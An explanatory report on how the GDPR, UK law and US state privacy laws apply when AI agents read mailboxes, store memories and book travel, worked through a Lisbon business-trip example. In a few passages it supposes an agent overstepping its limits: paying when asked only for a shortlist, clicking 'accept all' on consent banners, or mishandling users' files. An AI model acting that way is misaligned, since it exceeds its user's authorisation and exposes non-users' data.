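# Privacy, consent and legal compliance when LLM-based software acts on personal data

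## What happens to personal data when an AI agent acts for someone?

An AI agent is software in which a large language model (LLM), a statistical model trained on very large amounts of text, chooses and carries out steps toward a goal using tools such as email, browsers or databases. Organisations use agents to write code, compile reports, handle customer complaints and arrange travel. This usually involves reading someone's messages and files, and often logging in to accounts and spending money. Much of what the agent reads concerns people who never asked for its help. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, a general data protection law covers nearly all of this activity when an organisation is responsible for it, while in the United States several narrower laws cover parts of it. The European rules date from 2016, several years before such software existed.

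### From chatbot to agent

*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of research on agents and privacy, points out that a plain chatbot takes a question and returns text without keeping state, using outside data or taking actions. Privacy research therefore concentrated on whether a model would repeat personal details from its training text, and developers could guard against leaks at one place, the final answer.

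An agent runs the same kind of model in a loop. To search a mailbox, for example, the model writes a line of text naming the search tool and the words to look for. Conventional code, not the model, runs the search and adds the results to the text the model receives on its next turn. The cycle repeats, with further tool calls, until the model returns a final answer. The loop generates a good deal of material that the user never sees. Lahjouji and Colaco treat all of it as a place where personal data can leak: the queries, the results, the details passed to tools, the messages to other agents and whatever goes into memory.

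The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) describes equipping a model with tools as "scaffolding", and expects an agent to show four capabilities to some extent: perception of varied inputs, planning, action, and learning or memory. It excludes chatbots that have no external tools, even if their sellers market them as agents. Definitions vary, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) bases its own on the technical documentation of six developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. It defines an agent as a system that plans and executes multi-step actions through tools and other agents, with "minimal human intervention once objectives are set". The amount of human intervention is a design decision. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidelines from the Spanish regulator, the AEPD, distinguishes four settings, ranging from an agent that only proposes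 while a person operates to an agent that operates while a person watches.

A language model has no memory of its own, so designers add it as a separate component. The AEPD distinguishes the working memory an agent uses to do its job from the logs administrators keep to audit it and investigate faults. Working memory can be short-term, covering the current task, or long-term, carrying facts and habits into later sessions. Logs protect people by showing which records the agent opened and when, but they also hold another copy of the same personal data.

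An agent that could visit only public pages would be of little use in an office, so it uses credentials, either the user's login or its own machine account. Some products let the agent view the screen and move the cursor, which gives it access to everything the user can reach. Lahjouji and Colaco note that these delegated powers are often broader than any single task requires.

### A business trip, step by step

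The ICO lists travel booking among the things agents already do. Suppose an employee asks her company's AI agent to book two days in Lisbon for herself and a colleague. The agent searches her mailbox for the colleague's name and finds an old message mentioning his mobility impairment. It checks both calendars, sends the travellers' details to an outside booking service, pays with the company card, and stores a note of the colleague's needs for next time.

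The employee is the user. The colleague is a non-user, because the agent handles his data although he never chose to use the agent and may not know that it is running. Their employer is the deployer, the organisation that put the agent into use. It bought the agent from an agent provider, which pays a model company for access to a model. The booking service is not part of that arrangement and deals with the agent much as it would with any customer.

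In a common configuration the agent provider hosts the agent, the model runs on the model company's servers, and the data moves as follows.

| | Sender | Recipient | Content | Trace left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employee | Agent | Request naming the colleague, the city and the dates | Chat history; agent provider's log |
| 2 | Agent | Model company | The request, a list of tools, any stored notes | Request log, if the contract allows one |
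| 3 | Agent | Company mail server | Search for the colleague's name, under the employee's login | Access log, typically in the employee's name |
| 4 | Mail server | Agent | Matching messages, including the one about the impairment | Copy in working memory |
| 5 | Agent | Model company | Text of those messages | Further copy in the request log |
| 6 | Agent | Company calendar | Query about both people's free days | Access log |
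| 7 | Calendar | Agent, then model company | Free and busy times, perhaps with the titles of appointments | Working memory; request log |
| 8 | Agent | Booking service | Names, dates, contact details, request for a step-free room | Booking record under the service's own terms; agent's tool log |
| 9 | Booking service | Agent, then model company | Offers and prices | Working memory; request log |
| 10 | Agent | Booking service and its payment firm | Card details or a payment token, and the amount | Records at the payment firm, the bank and the employer |
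| 11 | Booking service | Hotel and airline | Names, dates, access needs | Guest and passenger records |
| 12 | Booking service | Agent, then model company | Confirmation and tickets | Working memory; request log; employee's mailbox |
| 13 | Agent | Long-term memory | Note that the colleague needs step-free access | Entry that stays until someone deletes it or it expires |
| 14 | Agent | Employee | Finished itinerary | Chat history |

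The employee takes part in two of these fourteen flows, the request and the itinerary. The colleague takes part in none, and unless someone forwards him the plan, he may learn the trip's details only at the hotel desk. The AEPD describes calls to outside tools as de facto partial outputs, in which data leaves the organisation mid-task, goes to someone other than the user, and can escape the notice of both the user and the organisation. Regulators use the term "invisible processing" when people do not know that an organisation is handling their information, and the ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* warns that this can keep them from exercising their rights.

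One sentence in one old email can end up in at least five places: the agent's working memory, the model company's log, the booking record, the hotel's guest file and the agent's long-term memory. If the employer runs the model on its own machines, nothing goes to a model company. If the agent provider divides memory by task and by user, the note about the colleague stays with travel bookings. The AEPD contrasts that design with a single large store that holds everything and leaves the agent to pick out what it needs. With a single store, the note could surface when a manager asks the assistant who should run a project abroad.

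The AEPD uses almost the same trip as an example. It reasons that a human office assistant or an outside travel agency would previously have used the same data and contacted the same services, so the legal analysis should begin by picturing a person or a firm doing each step. This approach works well for the booking but less well for the mailbox. A human assistant who wanted to know about a colleague's access needs would probably have asked him, and would not have sent his email to another company to understand it. The AEPD accepts that an agent's digital components can add further processing, which the organisation must assess separately.

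### The legal terms, applied to the trip

The main statute is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It applies to organisations established in the EU, wherever their computers are. It also applies to a company with no European office if that company offers goods or services to people in the Union or monitors their behaviour there, as shown in *CHAPTER I*, a copy of the opening articles from Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD. The UK kept the law when it left the EU. Its version, also titled *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), is amended separately by Parliament, and lawyers call it the UK GDPR. Regulators are now addressing agents directly. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced in its *DPC statement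 on AI agents* (2026) that it had been in contact in recent weeks with several global technology companies about agents and related model training.

*Personal data* is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The colleague's name, his calendar entries and the request for a step-free room all qualify. *Processing* covers practically anything an organisation can do with personal data, including collecting, consulting, disclosing, storing and erasing it. Every row of the table therefore describes processing, and a search counts even if the agent never uses the results. The *data subject* is the person whom the data is about. The employee and her colleague are both data subjects with the same standing, even though only she uses the agent.

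The *controller* is the person or organisation that decides why and how personal data is processed, and it bears most of the legal duties. The European Commission explains that employees who process personal data at work do so to fulfil their company's tasks as controller. The employer is therefore responsible for the mailbox search, and the employee who requested it does not become a controller by doing so. A *processor* handles data on a controller's behalf and on its instructions. The agent provider is a processor as long as it uses the data only to serve the employer, but the roles become contentious once suppliers use data for their own purposes. The agent itself has neither role. The ICO stresses that it is not a legal entity, and an organisation cannot shift responsibility onto it.

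Under the GDPR, all processing of personal data needs a *lawful basis*, which is one of six grounds in Article 6: consent, a contract with the data subject, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interests that the data subject's own interests do not override. An employer would often rely on legitimate interests to book staff travel. Processing information about the colleague's impairment also requires an exception under Article 9, such as explicit consent or certain duties under employment law. This is because health information is *special category data*, as is information on religion, politics, sexuality and similar matters, and Article 9 prohibits processing it without an exception. Asking the hotel for a step-free room in the colleague's name reveals much the same thing as naming the impairment, so Article 9 applies even if the message doesn't mention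 it.

The AEPD thinks the employer does not need a new legal basis merely because software has replaced a clerk, provided that the agent does nothing beyond the original processing. Additional processing needs its own legal basis and, for special category data, its own exception. The mailbox search and the stored note may both count as additional processing.

They also raise problems under two of the GDPR's general principles. *Data minimisation* requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose (Article 5). The AEPD gives the example of an organisation that wants to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could download the whole list, or it could ask the organiser about that one name. For the Lisbon trip, the equivalent is to ask the colleague whether he needs anything from the hotel, rather than have the agent go through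 every message that mentions him. Some of the people the ICO consulted would rather open up access from the start, arguing that agents perform better with more context. The ICO answers that possible future usefulness does not justify access.

*Purpose limitation* bars an organisation from collecting data for one purpose and then using it for an incompatible one. Whether the stored note breaks this rule depends on how the employer described its purpose. "Booking this trip" ends when the travellers come home, while "arranging staff travel" arguably covers the next trip too, for which a considerate employer might well want to keep the note. An open-ended purpose covers any use, which is why the ICO lists overly broad purposes among the new risks that agents bring. In *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work*, Hahn and Alva (2026) likewise warn that a purpose such as "assist the user"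 can turn into permission to do nearly anything. They propose building the purpose into the software by restricting which tools an agent can call, which data it can retrieve and which memories it can use. In the Lisbon case, that might mean a memory entry that only the travel task can open and that expires after a year.

The United States has no general federal privacy statute like the GDPR. According to Quinlan's *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (2026), three major proposals in Congress have run into disputes over how strong a national standard should be and how much it should override state law. Federal rules instead cover particular sectors. JD Supra's *Data Privacy in 2026* lists two of them, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) for health care and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act for finance. HIPAA mainly binds health-care providers and insurers, so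 it would not normally cover an impairment that someone mentions in office email.

States have filled part of the gap. Salow (2026), in *U.S. State Privacy Law Landscape Expands to 24 States*, counted 24 with comprehensive privacy laws by June 2026, four more than at the start of the year, though not all of the new laws had taken effect. These laws generally let people see, correct and delete their data and opt out of certain uses, and most require businesses to get consent before collecting or using sensitive information. They may not protect the colleague, because all of them except California's generally exempt data about people in their capacity as employees. The trip that needs both a lawful basis and an Article 9 exception in Madrid may therefore fall wholly outside Texas's comprehensive privacy law.

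### Consent, authorisation and platform permission

When people say that an agent "has permission", they may mean any of three things. *Consent* is the data subject's freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous agreement to a use of their personal data. *Authorisation* comes from the user, who instructs the agent or gives it power to act on her behalf. The ICO gives the example of a person who lets an agent make purchases up to a certain amount and requires it to ask before spending more. *Platform permission* comes from the operator of a website or service, who allows an agent to use its systems.

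In the trip described above, the employee authorised the agent by asking for the booking, which it made with her login and a company card, within the card's limit. She cannot consent on her colleague's behalf, and nobody asked him. If the booking service's terms also forbid automated visitors, the agent has the employee's authorisation but not the colleague's consent or the service's permission.

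Small changes to the facts reverse the result. Suppose the colleague has agreed in writing that the hotel should know about his impairment, and the booking service offers an interface for agents, but the employee asked only for a shortlist and the agent went ahead and paid. The colleague's consent (assuming it is valid) and the platform's permission are both in place, but the employee never authorised the purchase. Or suppose the agent provider has a contract that lets its agent use the booking site. That contract does not determine whether the colleague's health data may pass through the site.

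The consequences also depend on which permission is missing. Processing without consent is not necessarily unlawful, because the employer may have another legal basis for using the names and dates and another exception that covers the impairment. The employer may even prefer another basis, since consent is not freely given when a worker feels unable to refuse. If the booking was not authorised, the question is who pays for the two nights in Lisbon. If the platform did not give permission, the dispute is between the site's operator and whoever sent the agent.

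The AEPD warns that an agent could give consents or enter into contracts on a user's behalf by mistake, under attack or in exchange for access to a service. On a booking site, one click on "accept all" might accept the terms of sale, allow advertising cookies and agree to share both travellers' details with partner companies. The employee's instruction to book a trip plausibly covers the terms of sale, but it is much harder to argue that it covers the cookies, and it cannot count as the colleague's agreement to anything.

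## When does a user's permission count as valid consent?

An employee who types "sort out my trip" authorises her agent to act, but she seldom consents, in the GDPR's sense, to everything the agent then does with her personal data. Article 4(11) defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Article 7 also requires the controller to be able to prove consent, keep the request for it separate from other matters in the same document, and make withdrawing it as easy as giving it. If any of these conditions is not met, the consent is invalid, and the processing is unlawful unless another lawful basis covers it.

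### Testing an open-ended instruction

The instruction meets the requirement that consent be unambiguous better than it meets the others. Typing it is an affirmative act, and it leaves no doubt that the employee wants a booking and that an airline will need her name. It is much less clear that she wants the agent to search years of email, and the agent provider's terms of service cannot settle that question. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025), discussing research software that records people's browsing, explains that valid consent in Europe cannot come from the fine print in terms and conditions or from a failure to opt out.

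Consent is specific when the user agrees to a stated purpose and can choose separately for each one. Read narrowly, "sort out my trip" has the single purpose of arranging this journey. It covers sending the user's name and dates to an airline, but not building a lasting profile of her travel habits or letting the agent's provider use her messages to improve its product. It is harder to tell which recipients the consent covers, because the agent chooses them as it works. In an example from *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), an agent sends its user's address to one restaurant's provider and fails to get a table. It then moves on to another restaurant, which the user might have preferred all along, but the first provider already has the address.

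For her consent to be informed, the employee must know at least who the controller is and what it will use the data for. She knows her employer, but she may not know that the text of her messages goes to a model company. The AEPD expects organisations to tell both users and data subjects when an agent brings in new recipients of data, and that duty applies whichever lawful basis the employer chooses. The employer can describe the model company in advance, but it cannot name a booking service that the agent has not yet found.

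For office agents, the hardest condition of valid consent to meet is that it be freely given. Under Recital 43 of the GDPR, a controller should not rely on consent where there is a clear imbalance between it and the data subject. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the national regulators, concluded in its 2020 guidelines on consent that this imbalance rules out consent for most processing at work. It allowed exceptions where workers can refuse without adverse consequences. If the company has closed its travel desk and employees can book trips only through the office agent, an employee's agreement is unlikely to count as freely given. If she can phone a travel agency instead without repercussions, her consent may be valid.

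Consumers face a different pressure when a company makes consent a condition of its service. Article 7(4) of the GDPR casts doubt on such consent if the service does not need the data. Some websites make visitors choose between paying and accepting tracking. *Explaining consented data* (Rijo, 2026) reports that these sites record 99.9% consent, but puts the real figure at between 0.16% and 7%. An agent provider would be open to the same objection if it required access to a user's whole mailbox to book one flight.

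The employee gave her instruction in one sentence, so one sentence should be enough to withdraw her consent. Withdrawal does not make the earlier processing unlawful, but it should stop further processing, which is difficult with agents. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* points out that another agent further down the chain may continue as if the consent were still valid, and that later recipients may already have stored the data. The AEPD suggests a mechanism that lets people change or revoke consent at any time, by type of data, type of processing and recipient. Typing "forget what you know about my trips" may fall well short of this. The AEPD distinguishes switching off an agent's stored memory from sending a message that tells the agent to disregard it.

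### Contract and legitimate interests

Since consent fits so poorly, a careful employer will look for another legal basis in Article 6. The contract basis covers processing that is necessary to perform a contract with the data subject, or to take steps that the data subject requests before making one. It suits a consumer who pays an agent service to book her own holiday, because the service needs her name, dates and payment details to make the booking. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in a 2023 case involving Meta that "necessary" processing must be objectively indispensable to the service. Training a model on the customer's mailbox would not meet that test. If the customer also asks the service to book for a friend, the contract basis does not cover the friend's data, because the friend has no contract with the service.

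At the office, legitimate interests is usually the better legal basis. The AEPD sets out three requirements: the controller must clearly identify the interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the data subject's interests or fundamental rights must not override it. Sending two names and two dates to a booking service easily meets these requirements, because business travel is a real interest, nobody can book a seat without a name, and any employee would expect the data to be sent.

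The mailbox search is hard to justify under the second part. Finding a suitable room for the colleague is a legitimate interest, but the employer could ask him what he needs. The Court of Justice made a similar point in a 2024 judgment about a Dutch tennis federation that had passed members' details to sponsors for payment. It observed that the federation could have informed its members beforehand and asked whether they agreed. The third part also counts against the employer, because the balancing takes account of people's reasonable expectations. Someone who mentions an impairment to a workmate does not expect software to retrieve the remark two years later for travel arrangements.

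Different steps in a single trip can therefore have different legal bases, so an employer that records just "consent" or "legitimate interests" for the whole agent is probably partly wrong.

### The old message about an impairment

Suppose the colleague wrote that message to ask for a ground-floor meeting room. Using it to choose a hotel is a new purpose. Without fresh consent or a specific legal rule, Article 6(4) lets a controller reuse data only if the new purpose is compatible with the old one. It lists five factors to consider: the link between the purposes, the context in which the controller collected the data, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption.

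The two purposes are fairly close, since arranging meeting rooms and hotel rooms both involve physical access at work. The context is less favourable, because he was writing to one person about one meeting. The data concerns health, which also weighs against reuse. A step-free room would benefit him, but the stored note would seriously harm him if it later put a manager off sending him abroad. It would help the employer's case if only the travel task could open the memory entry. On balance, the hotel request might pass, but using the note to choose staff for projects would almost certainly fail. The AEPD notes that even when the new purpose is compatible, the controller must tell the data subject about it before the further processing begins.

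Even when a new use of health data is compatible with the purpose it was collected for, Article 9 of the GDPR separately bans that use unless an exception applies. The best-known exception is *explicit consent*, which requires an express statement, such as a written reply or a tick beside a plainly worded question, and cannot be inferred from conduct. The colleague's old email is not explicit consent, because telling a workmate about an impairment is not the same as agreeing to let a hotel in Lisbon know about it.

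The agent could easily fix this by sending the colleague a short message before it contacts the booking service, naming the hotel and the information it would share, explaining why, and giving him a clear way to say no. He gains from agreeing and loses little by declining, since he could still book the room himself, so this may be one of the rarer cases in which a worker's consent is freely given.

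The employer may instead be able to use the exception for employment-law duties, which applies where EU or national law authorises the processing and provides safeguards. EU equality law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for disabled workers, so the exception plausibly covers asking the hotel for a step-free room once the colleague has said he needs one. It would not cover a diagnosis, and it is a weak justification for searching his correspondence.

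Nobody can tell whether a message contains health data until something has read it. An agent searching for travel dates may come across the impairment by accident, and by then it has already processed the data. The AEPD recommends filtering the data that passes between an agent's steps, including checks for special category data that the task does not need. Such a filter also has to read the message, but it can run on the employer's own machines and stop the text from going any further.

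### Can an agent click "accept" for its user?

Agents that use websites encounter cookie consent banners. The EU's ePrivacy Directive and the UK's Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations (PECR) require a site to get the user's consent before storing or reading information on their device, unless doing so is strictly necessary for the service. The GDPR provides for consent on another person's behalf only for children, whose parents may give it, and has no rule about software consenting for a user.

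Software can arguably sometimes convey a person's consent, since Recital 32 lists "choosing technical settings" as one way to signal agreement. A user who tells her agent to accept audience measurement on news sites and refuse advertising everywhere has made a choice, and the agent communicates it much as a browser setting would. But she made that choice before she knew which sites the agent would visit or which companies were behind each banner, so her agreement may be neither specific nor informed. When a model clicks "accept all" because the banner covers the page it needs, the click does not indicate her wishes. Refusal is easier to delegate than agreement because a refusal doesn't have to meet any conditions to be valid.

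The AEPD takes a cautious view. It accepts that an outside service may ask an agent's user to consent to the service's own data processing, provided that the user is not misled about whom she is dealing with and the agent cannot give consent automatically "without some kind of control". It does not define that control, though it recommends human approval before actions that could create legal liability. It also proposes replacing the user's identity with one-time tokens, so that any consent the agent gives is not linked to an identifiable person. This might work for a news site, but a hotel needs the guest's name.

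Even if an agent has authority to accept terms of sale, consent to data sharing hidden in those terms would be invalid, because Article 7 of the GDPR requires the request for consent to be clearly distinguishable from the other terms.

In the UK, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (13 November 2026) examines how LLMs and agents, including agents that act for consumers, are changing online advertising. Its central finding is that they create no new set of data protection requirements. People's choices must continue to shape how organisations use information about them, and greater automation should help companies pass on consent choices, preference signals and withdrawals along the advertising supply chain. A shop or advertising firm therefore cannot assume that a user's earlier refusal has lapsed because an agent now acts for them.

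The ICO also sees an opportunity, suggesting that an agent could protect people's information more vigilantly than they do themselves. Its *Innovation opportunities* reports that two in five UK adults surveyed said they never read cookie policies or settings. *The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026) proposes such an agent, which would make routine consent choices from a profile of its user, refer unclear or risky cases to the user, and keep its reasoning open to review. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) is more critical of AI-made consent choices because agents may make poor predictions, leave people with less power over their own data, or serve someone else's interests.

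Even software that managed a user's consent perfectly would depend on websites respecting the user's choices. *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that after Google removed an Analytics setting in June, the share of sites in Europe that kept tracking users who had rejected cookies rose from 52% to 56%. The figures come from Privado, a privacy technology vendor with a commercial interest in the problem.

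### How people answer permission prompts

The obvious way to give users control is to ask them each time. Several studies suggest that people answer these prompts carelessly, or at least that current prompts give them little chance to answer well.

The largest of these studies, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), recruited 205 people in the United States and excluded two for invalid responses. Participants imagined training a future personal assistant and made 20 decisions about sharing data with tools. For each decision, they could share always, share this time, refuse this time or refuse always. In five of the 20 decisions, the researchers added data that the task did not need.

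No participant shared exactly what the task required in every decision, and sharing too much was far more common than sharing too little. When people wrongly believed that unneeded data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. When they correctly saw that it was unnecessary, they still refused only 62.5% of the time. They were more careful with obviously sensitive items, withholding social security numbers in about 46% of cases even where the task called for them. Participants had answered questions about their privacy concerns beforehand and saw a warning with every decision, so people at work may well be less careful. However, the participants may have been less careful than usual because none of their real data was at stake.

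The answers about travel apply directly to the Lisbon trip. For email used in a travel task, 34% of participants chose permanent sharing and 51% chose to share once and be asked again. Permanent sharing was chosen by 44% for calendars but only 18% for cloud folders, which in these scenarios held things like passport scans. Most participants would therefore not have granted standing access to the mailbox. They were also deciding about their own data, and the study did not measure how willing people are to share a colleague's.

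Smaller studies suggest that fatigue leads users to approve requests without reviewing them properly. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that only three of its 16 participants read permission prompts carefully, and that 13 clicked "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. The participants came from university mailing lists and LinkedIn, and most used agents daily, so the proportions may not hold for other people. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, often because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. Because the reports cover only accidents, they cannot show how often approval works.

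Better prompts help users limit the permissions they grant. The system tested in *Options, Not Clicks* offers permissions limited to a particular scope, and participants chose limited permissions 3.5 times as often with it as with the ordinary prompts. They also rated it higher on informed consent. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate points, instead of only at the end, cut the time to finish a task by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. These results concern efficiency and catching errors, and don't show whether people understood where their data went.

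In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The agents tended toward two extremes, either prompting users frequently or having an AI reviewer approve actions with little explanation. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that fell under a permission policy, and users could not approve actions in advance. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, Michael and Roesner found no way to set permission policies for the browser.

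Wu and colleagues prefer to predict users' answers to permission prompts. Their model, trained on a person's past decisions and those of similar people, matched participants' choices 85% of the time, and 94% when only its most confident predictions were counted. *PrivacySIM* (2026) uses the same data as evidence that preferences vary widely between people and contexts, which is a reason to avoid a single default. Prediction looks promising as a means of authorisation, but it has a legal flaw as a means of consent, because even a good guess about what a user would say is not an indication given by that user. Permission prompts have a milder version of this flaw, because a log of clicks does not prove that the user consented, as Article 7 obliges the controller to do.

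### California: notice first, consent later

US privacy law mostly avoids these problems by requiring consent less often. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), a business that meets certain size or data-trading thresholds needs no lawful basis to begin collecting personal data. It must notify people of what it collects and why, and they may then tell it to stop selling or sharing their data, or to limit certain uses of sensitive information. The Act covers employees, so if the Lisbon travellers worked in Los Angeles for a large enough company, the colleague would be entitled to a notice and could, in some circumstances, restrict the use of his health information. He would have to request the restriction himself, and he would first need to know that the agent had found the message.

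California's privacy regulations still require consent before a business uses data for a purpose that people would not reasonably expect and that is incompatible with the purpose it disclosed, a rule that resembles the European compatibility test. The CCPA's definition of consent also follows the GDPR's closely, and it expressly excludes acceptance of broad terms of use and agreement obtained through manipulative design. Unlike the GDPR, it lists who may consent for an adult, such as a guardian or the holder of a power of attorney, and an AI agent is neither of these.

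However, software may refuse on a Californian's behalf. Businesses must treat a browser signal such as Global Privacy Control as a valid request to opt out of the sale or sharing of data, and from January 2027 state law requires browsers to offer such a signal. Compliance is again weak. According to Privado figures cited by Woollaston, 87% of US sites ignored opt-out signals after the change at Google, up from 81%.

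Federal enforcement partly fills the gap between giving users notice and getting their consent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive practices, and Hahn and Alva conclude from its settlement with General Motors that connected services cannot collect and disclose sensitive data for purposes their users don't know about. An agent sold as a travel assistant that built health profiles without telling users would be an obvious target.

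### Are agents and consent law mismatched?

Some scholars think the problem goes deeper than badly designed prompts. *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*, an analysis by Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) in September 2026, argues that agents do not fit the assumptions behind the GDPR and the CCPA. Consent and purpose limitation assume that someone can state, before processing starts, what will happen and why. If an agent pursues an open-ended goal and revises its plans as it goes, neither the agent nor its provider can state this in advance, so the analysis concludes that the two principles become "functionally obsolete". It also argues that the line between personal and non-personal data collapses once a system draws on whatever context it can find.

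The case against blanket consent is strong. When an employee consents in advance, even a long notice cannot specify which booking service the agent will later choose.

Hahn and Alva, writing two weeks earlier, hold that there is "no AI exceptionalism" in privacy law. They concede that an agent may decide for itself what data it needs, move information between contexts and act before its user understands what has happened. But they argue that a company can limit an agent's actions even when it cannot predict them. They would build limits into the software that apply whatever plan the model produces, including limits on moving data between contexts and steps the user must confirm. They also want controls moved from the privacy notice into the product, at the point where the agent acts.

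Hahn and Alva make the stronger argument about purpose limitation. The unpredictability that Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen describe comes partly from a company's choice to give an agent a vague goal and a wide set of tools. An employer can, for example, limit a travel agent to arranging travel. Data protection law has also never depended on consent as heavily as the mismatch argument implies, since five of the six lawful bases don't require it.

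They are less convincing on consent itself, because their remedy relies on people using controls at the moment of action, which the prompt studies show people tend to do poorly. It also does nothing for the colleague, who never sees the controls. The two sides ultimately disagree about how useful an agent can be within limits narrow enough to describe beforehand. Michael and Roesner's survey of 21 proposed permission systems suggests that a useful agent with such limits is still hard to engineer. None of the systems fully combined low user effort, formally precise rules and predictable enforcement.

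Regulators have so far sided with existing law. In addition to the finding in *AdTech 3.0*, Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that the ICO's Richard Nevinson said in October that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance".

### Proposals to change the lawful bases

The European Commission's digital omnibus, proposed in November 2025, would amend the GDPR to confirm that developing and operating AI can count as a legitimate interest. Controllers would still have to weigh that interest against the rights and interests of the people whose data they use, and to get consent where a law specifically requires it. The omnibus would also add an Article 9 exception for special category data that remains in an AI system or its training data despite the controller's efforts to keep it out. In July 2026, the UK government still described the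 package as a proposal.

Neither change would make much difference to the Lisbon trip. The employer can already argue legitimate interests, and the mailbox search would still have to be necessary. The Article 9 exception covers leftover data that is present incidentally, whereas an agent that picks a room because of the colleague's impairment uses that information deliberately. A less noticed part of the proposal could matter more for agents because it would require most websites to accept machine-readable signals that give or refuse consent. Software might then have a recognised way to communicate a user's decision.

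The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a list of "recognised legitimate interests", including crime prevention and the safeguarding of vulnerable people, for which an organisation can skip the balancing test. Travel booking is not on the list, though ministers can add to it by regulations. The Act also lets sites use analytics cookies on an opt-out basis, but they still need consent for advertising cookies (Rijo, 2026, *Data (Use and Access) Act*). The rule on advertising may change too. The ICO's *Report for DSIT on changes to regulation 6 PECR for online advertising* (2026) sets out a preferred approach under which publishers could show some advertising, with safeguards, to people who have not consented.

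In *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data‑intensive technologies* (2026), a call for evidence that closed on 9 September, the UK government asked how organisations use consent as a lawful basis in agentic AI and how they carry out the balancing test. It left open whether it would respond with guidance, targeted changes or more fundamental reform. The ICO ran a separate call for evidence on agents until 20 November. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, says it will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The code can explain how the lawful bases apply to an agent, but only ministers and Parliament can change those bases.

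## What rights do people have over data an agent reads, remembers or passes on?

An employee who connects her mailbox to an agent gives it access to other people's messages as well as her own. In the Lisbon example, the mailbox holds the colleague's remark about his impairment. It may also hold a client's complaint about a named assistant, or a supplier's apology for missing a meeting because a partner was in surgery. These people are non-users who have no account with the agent provider and no settings to change.

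The GDPR gives other people whose data an agent handles the same rights as the user. A controller must tell them that it is using their data, give them a copy on request, correct errors, delete what it has no good reason to keep, and consider their objections. The exemption for household use may free a private individual from these duties, but it does not free a company that acts as a controller when handling the same data.

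### The Irish regulator's position on private messages

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) warned that connecting an agent to email or direct messages gives it access "on an unprecedented scale" to some of the most private data about a person. The DPC was also concerned about the people who write to an agent's user, who probably don't know that the agent exists or could process their data.

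Several companies had planned to train their models on data that agents and similar tools extracted from private messages, but the regulator obtained commitments that they will not. It told them that such training is a "serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and does not comply with the GDPR. It intends to make sure the companies keep these commitments and to take further regulatory action where necessary.

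The regulator's position on special category data is less absolute. Companies may not train on such data "unless in full compliance with the GDPR", so a company that can satisfy Article 9 could still do so. Several companies have promised not to use it, and talks on this and other issues continue. The regulator also sees significant risks in connecting an agent to an app that holds health data, even if no training follows.

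The finding on private messages is firm, but it came from talks with companies, not a formal decision. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the Data Protection Commission describes its supervision work as voluntary engagement, distinct from formal inquiries. No court has tested the finding. The regulator also did not name the companies, according to Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI*, so outsiders cannot check who promised what.

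The Data Protection Commission was less strict about LinkedIn's plan to train on its users' data. In its earlier *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training*, it declined to approve the plan but accepted that extra measures had sufficiently addressed its concerns. Users could object through a switch in their settings or a form. This kind of opt-out protects private messages much less, because the other person in the conversation can't control the account holder's switch.

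The December statement covers only training. The regulator did not decide whether an agent may read a non-user's messages to carry out a task, keep notes about that person or send the details elsewhere. It will keep assessing other issues with agents alongside its European counterparts. The colleague's old email should therefore stay out of these companies' training data, but whether an agent may use it in other ways still depends on the GDPR's general rules.

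### Telling people that an agent has read about them

Article 14 of the GDPR applies when a controller gets personal data from anyone other than the data subject. The controller must tell the person who it is, why it is using the data and on what lawful basis. It must also explain what kinds of data it holds, where they came from, who will receive them, how long it will keep them and what rights the person has. It must do this within a reasonable period of at most one month, or by the time it first contacts the person or discloses the data to another recipient, if that is sooner. A processor counts as a recipient, so on a literal reading the deadline passes within seconds when an agent searches a mailbox and sends the messages to the model company.

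If people write to the employer themselves, the employer arguably collects the data from them, so Article 13 applies instead. The employer must then give them much the same information when it collects the data, and the only exception is for people who already have that information. The colleague's email probably falls under Article 13, while the supplier's message about a partner's surgery falls under Article 14.

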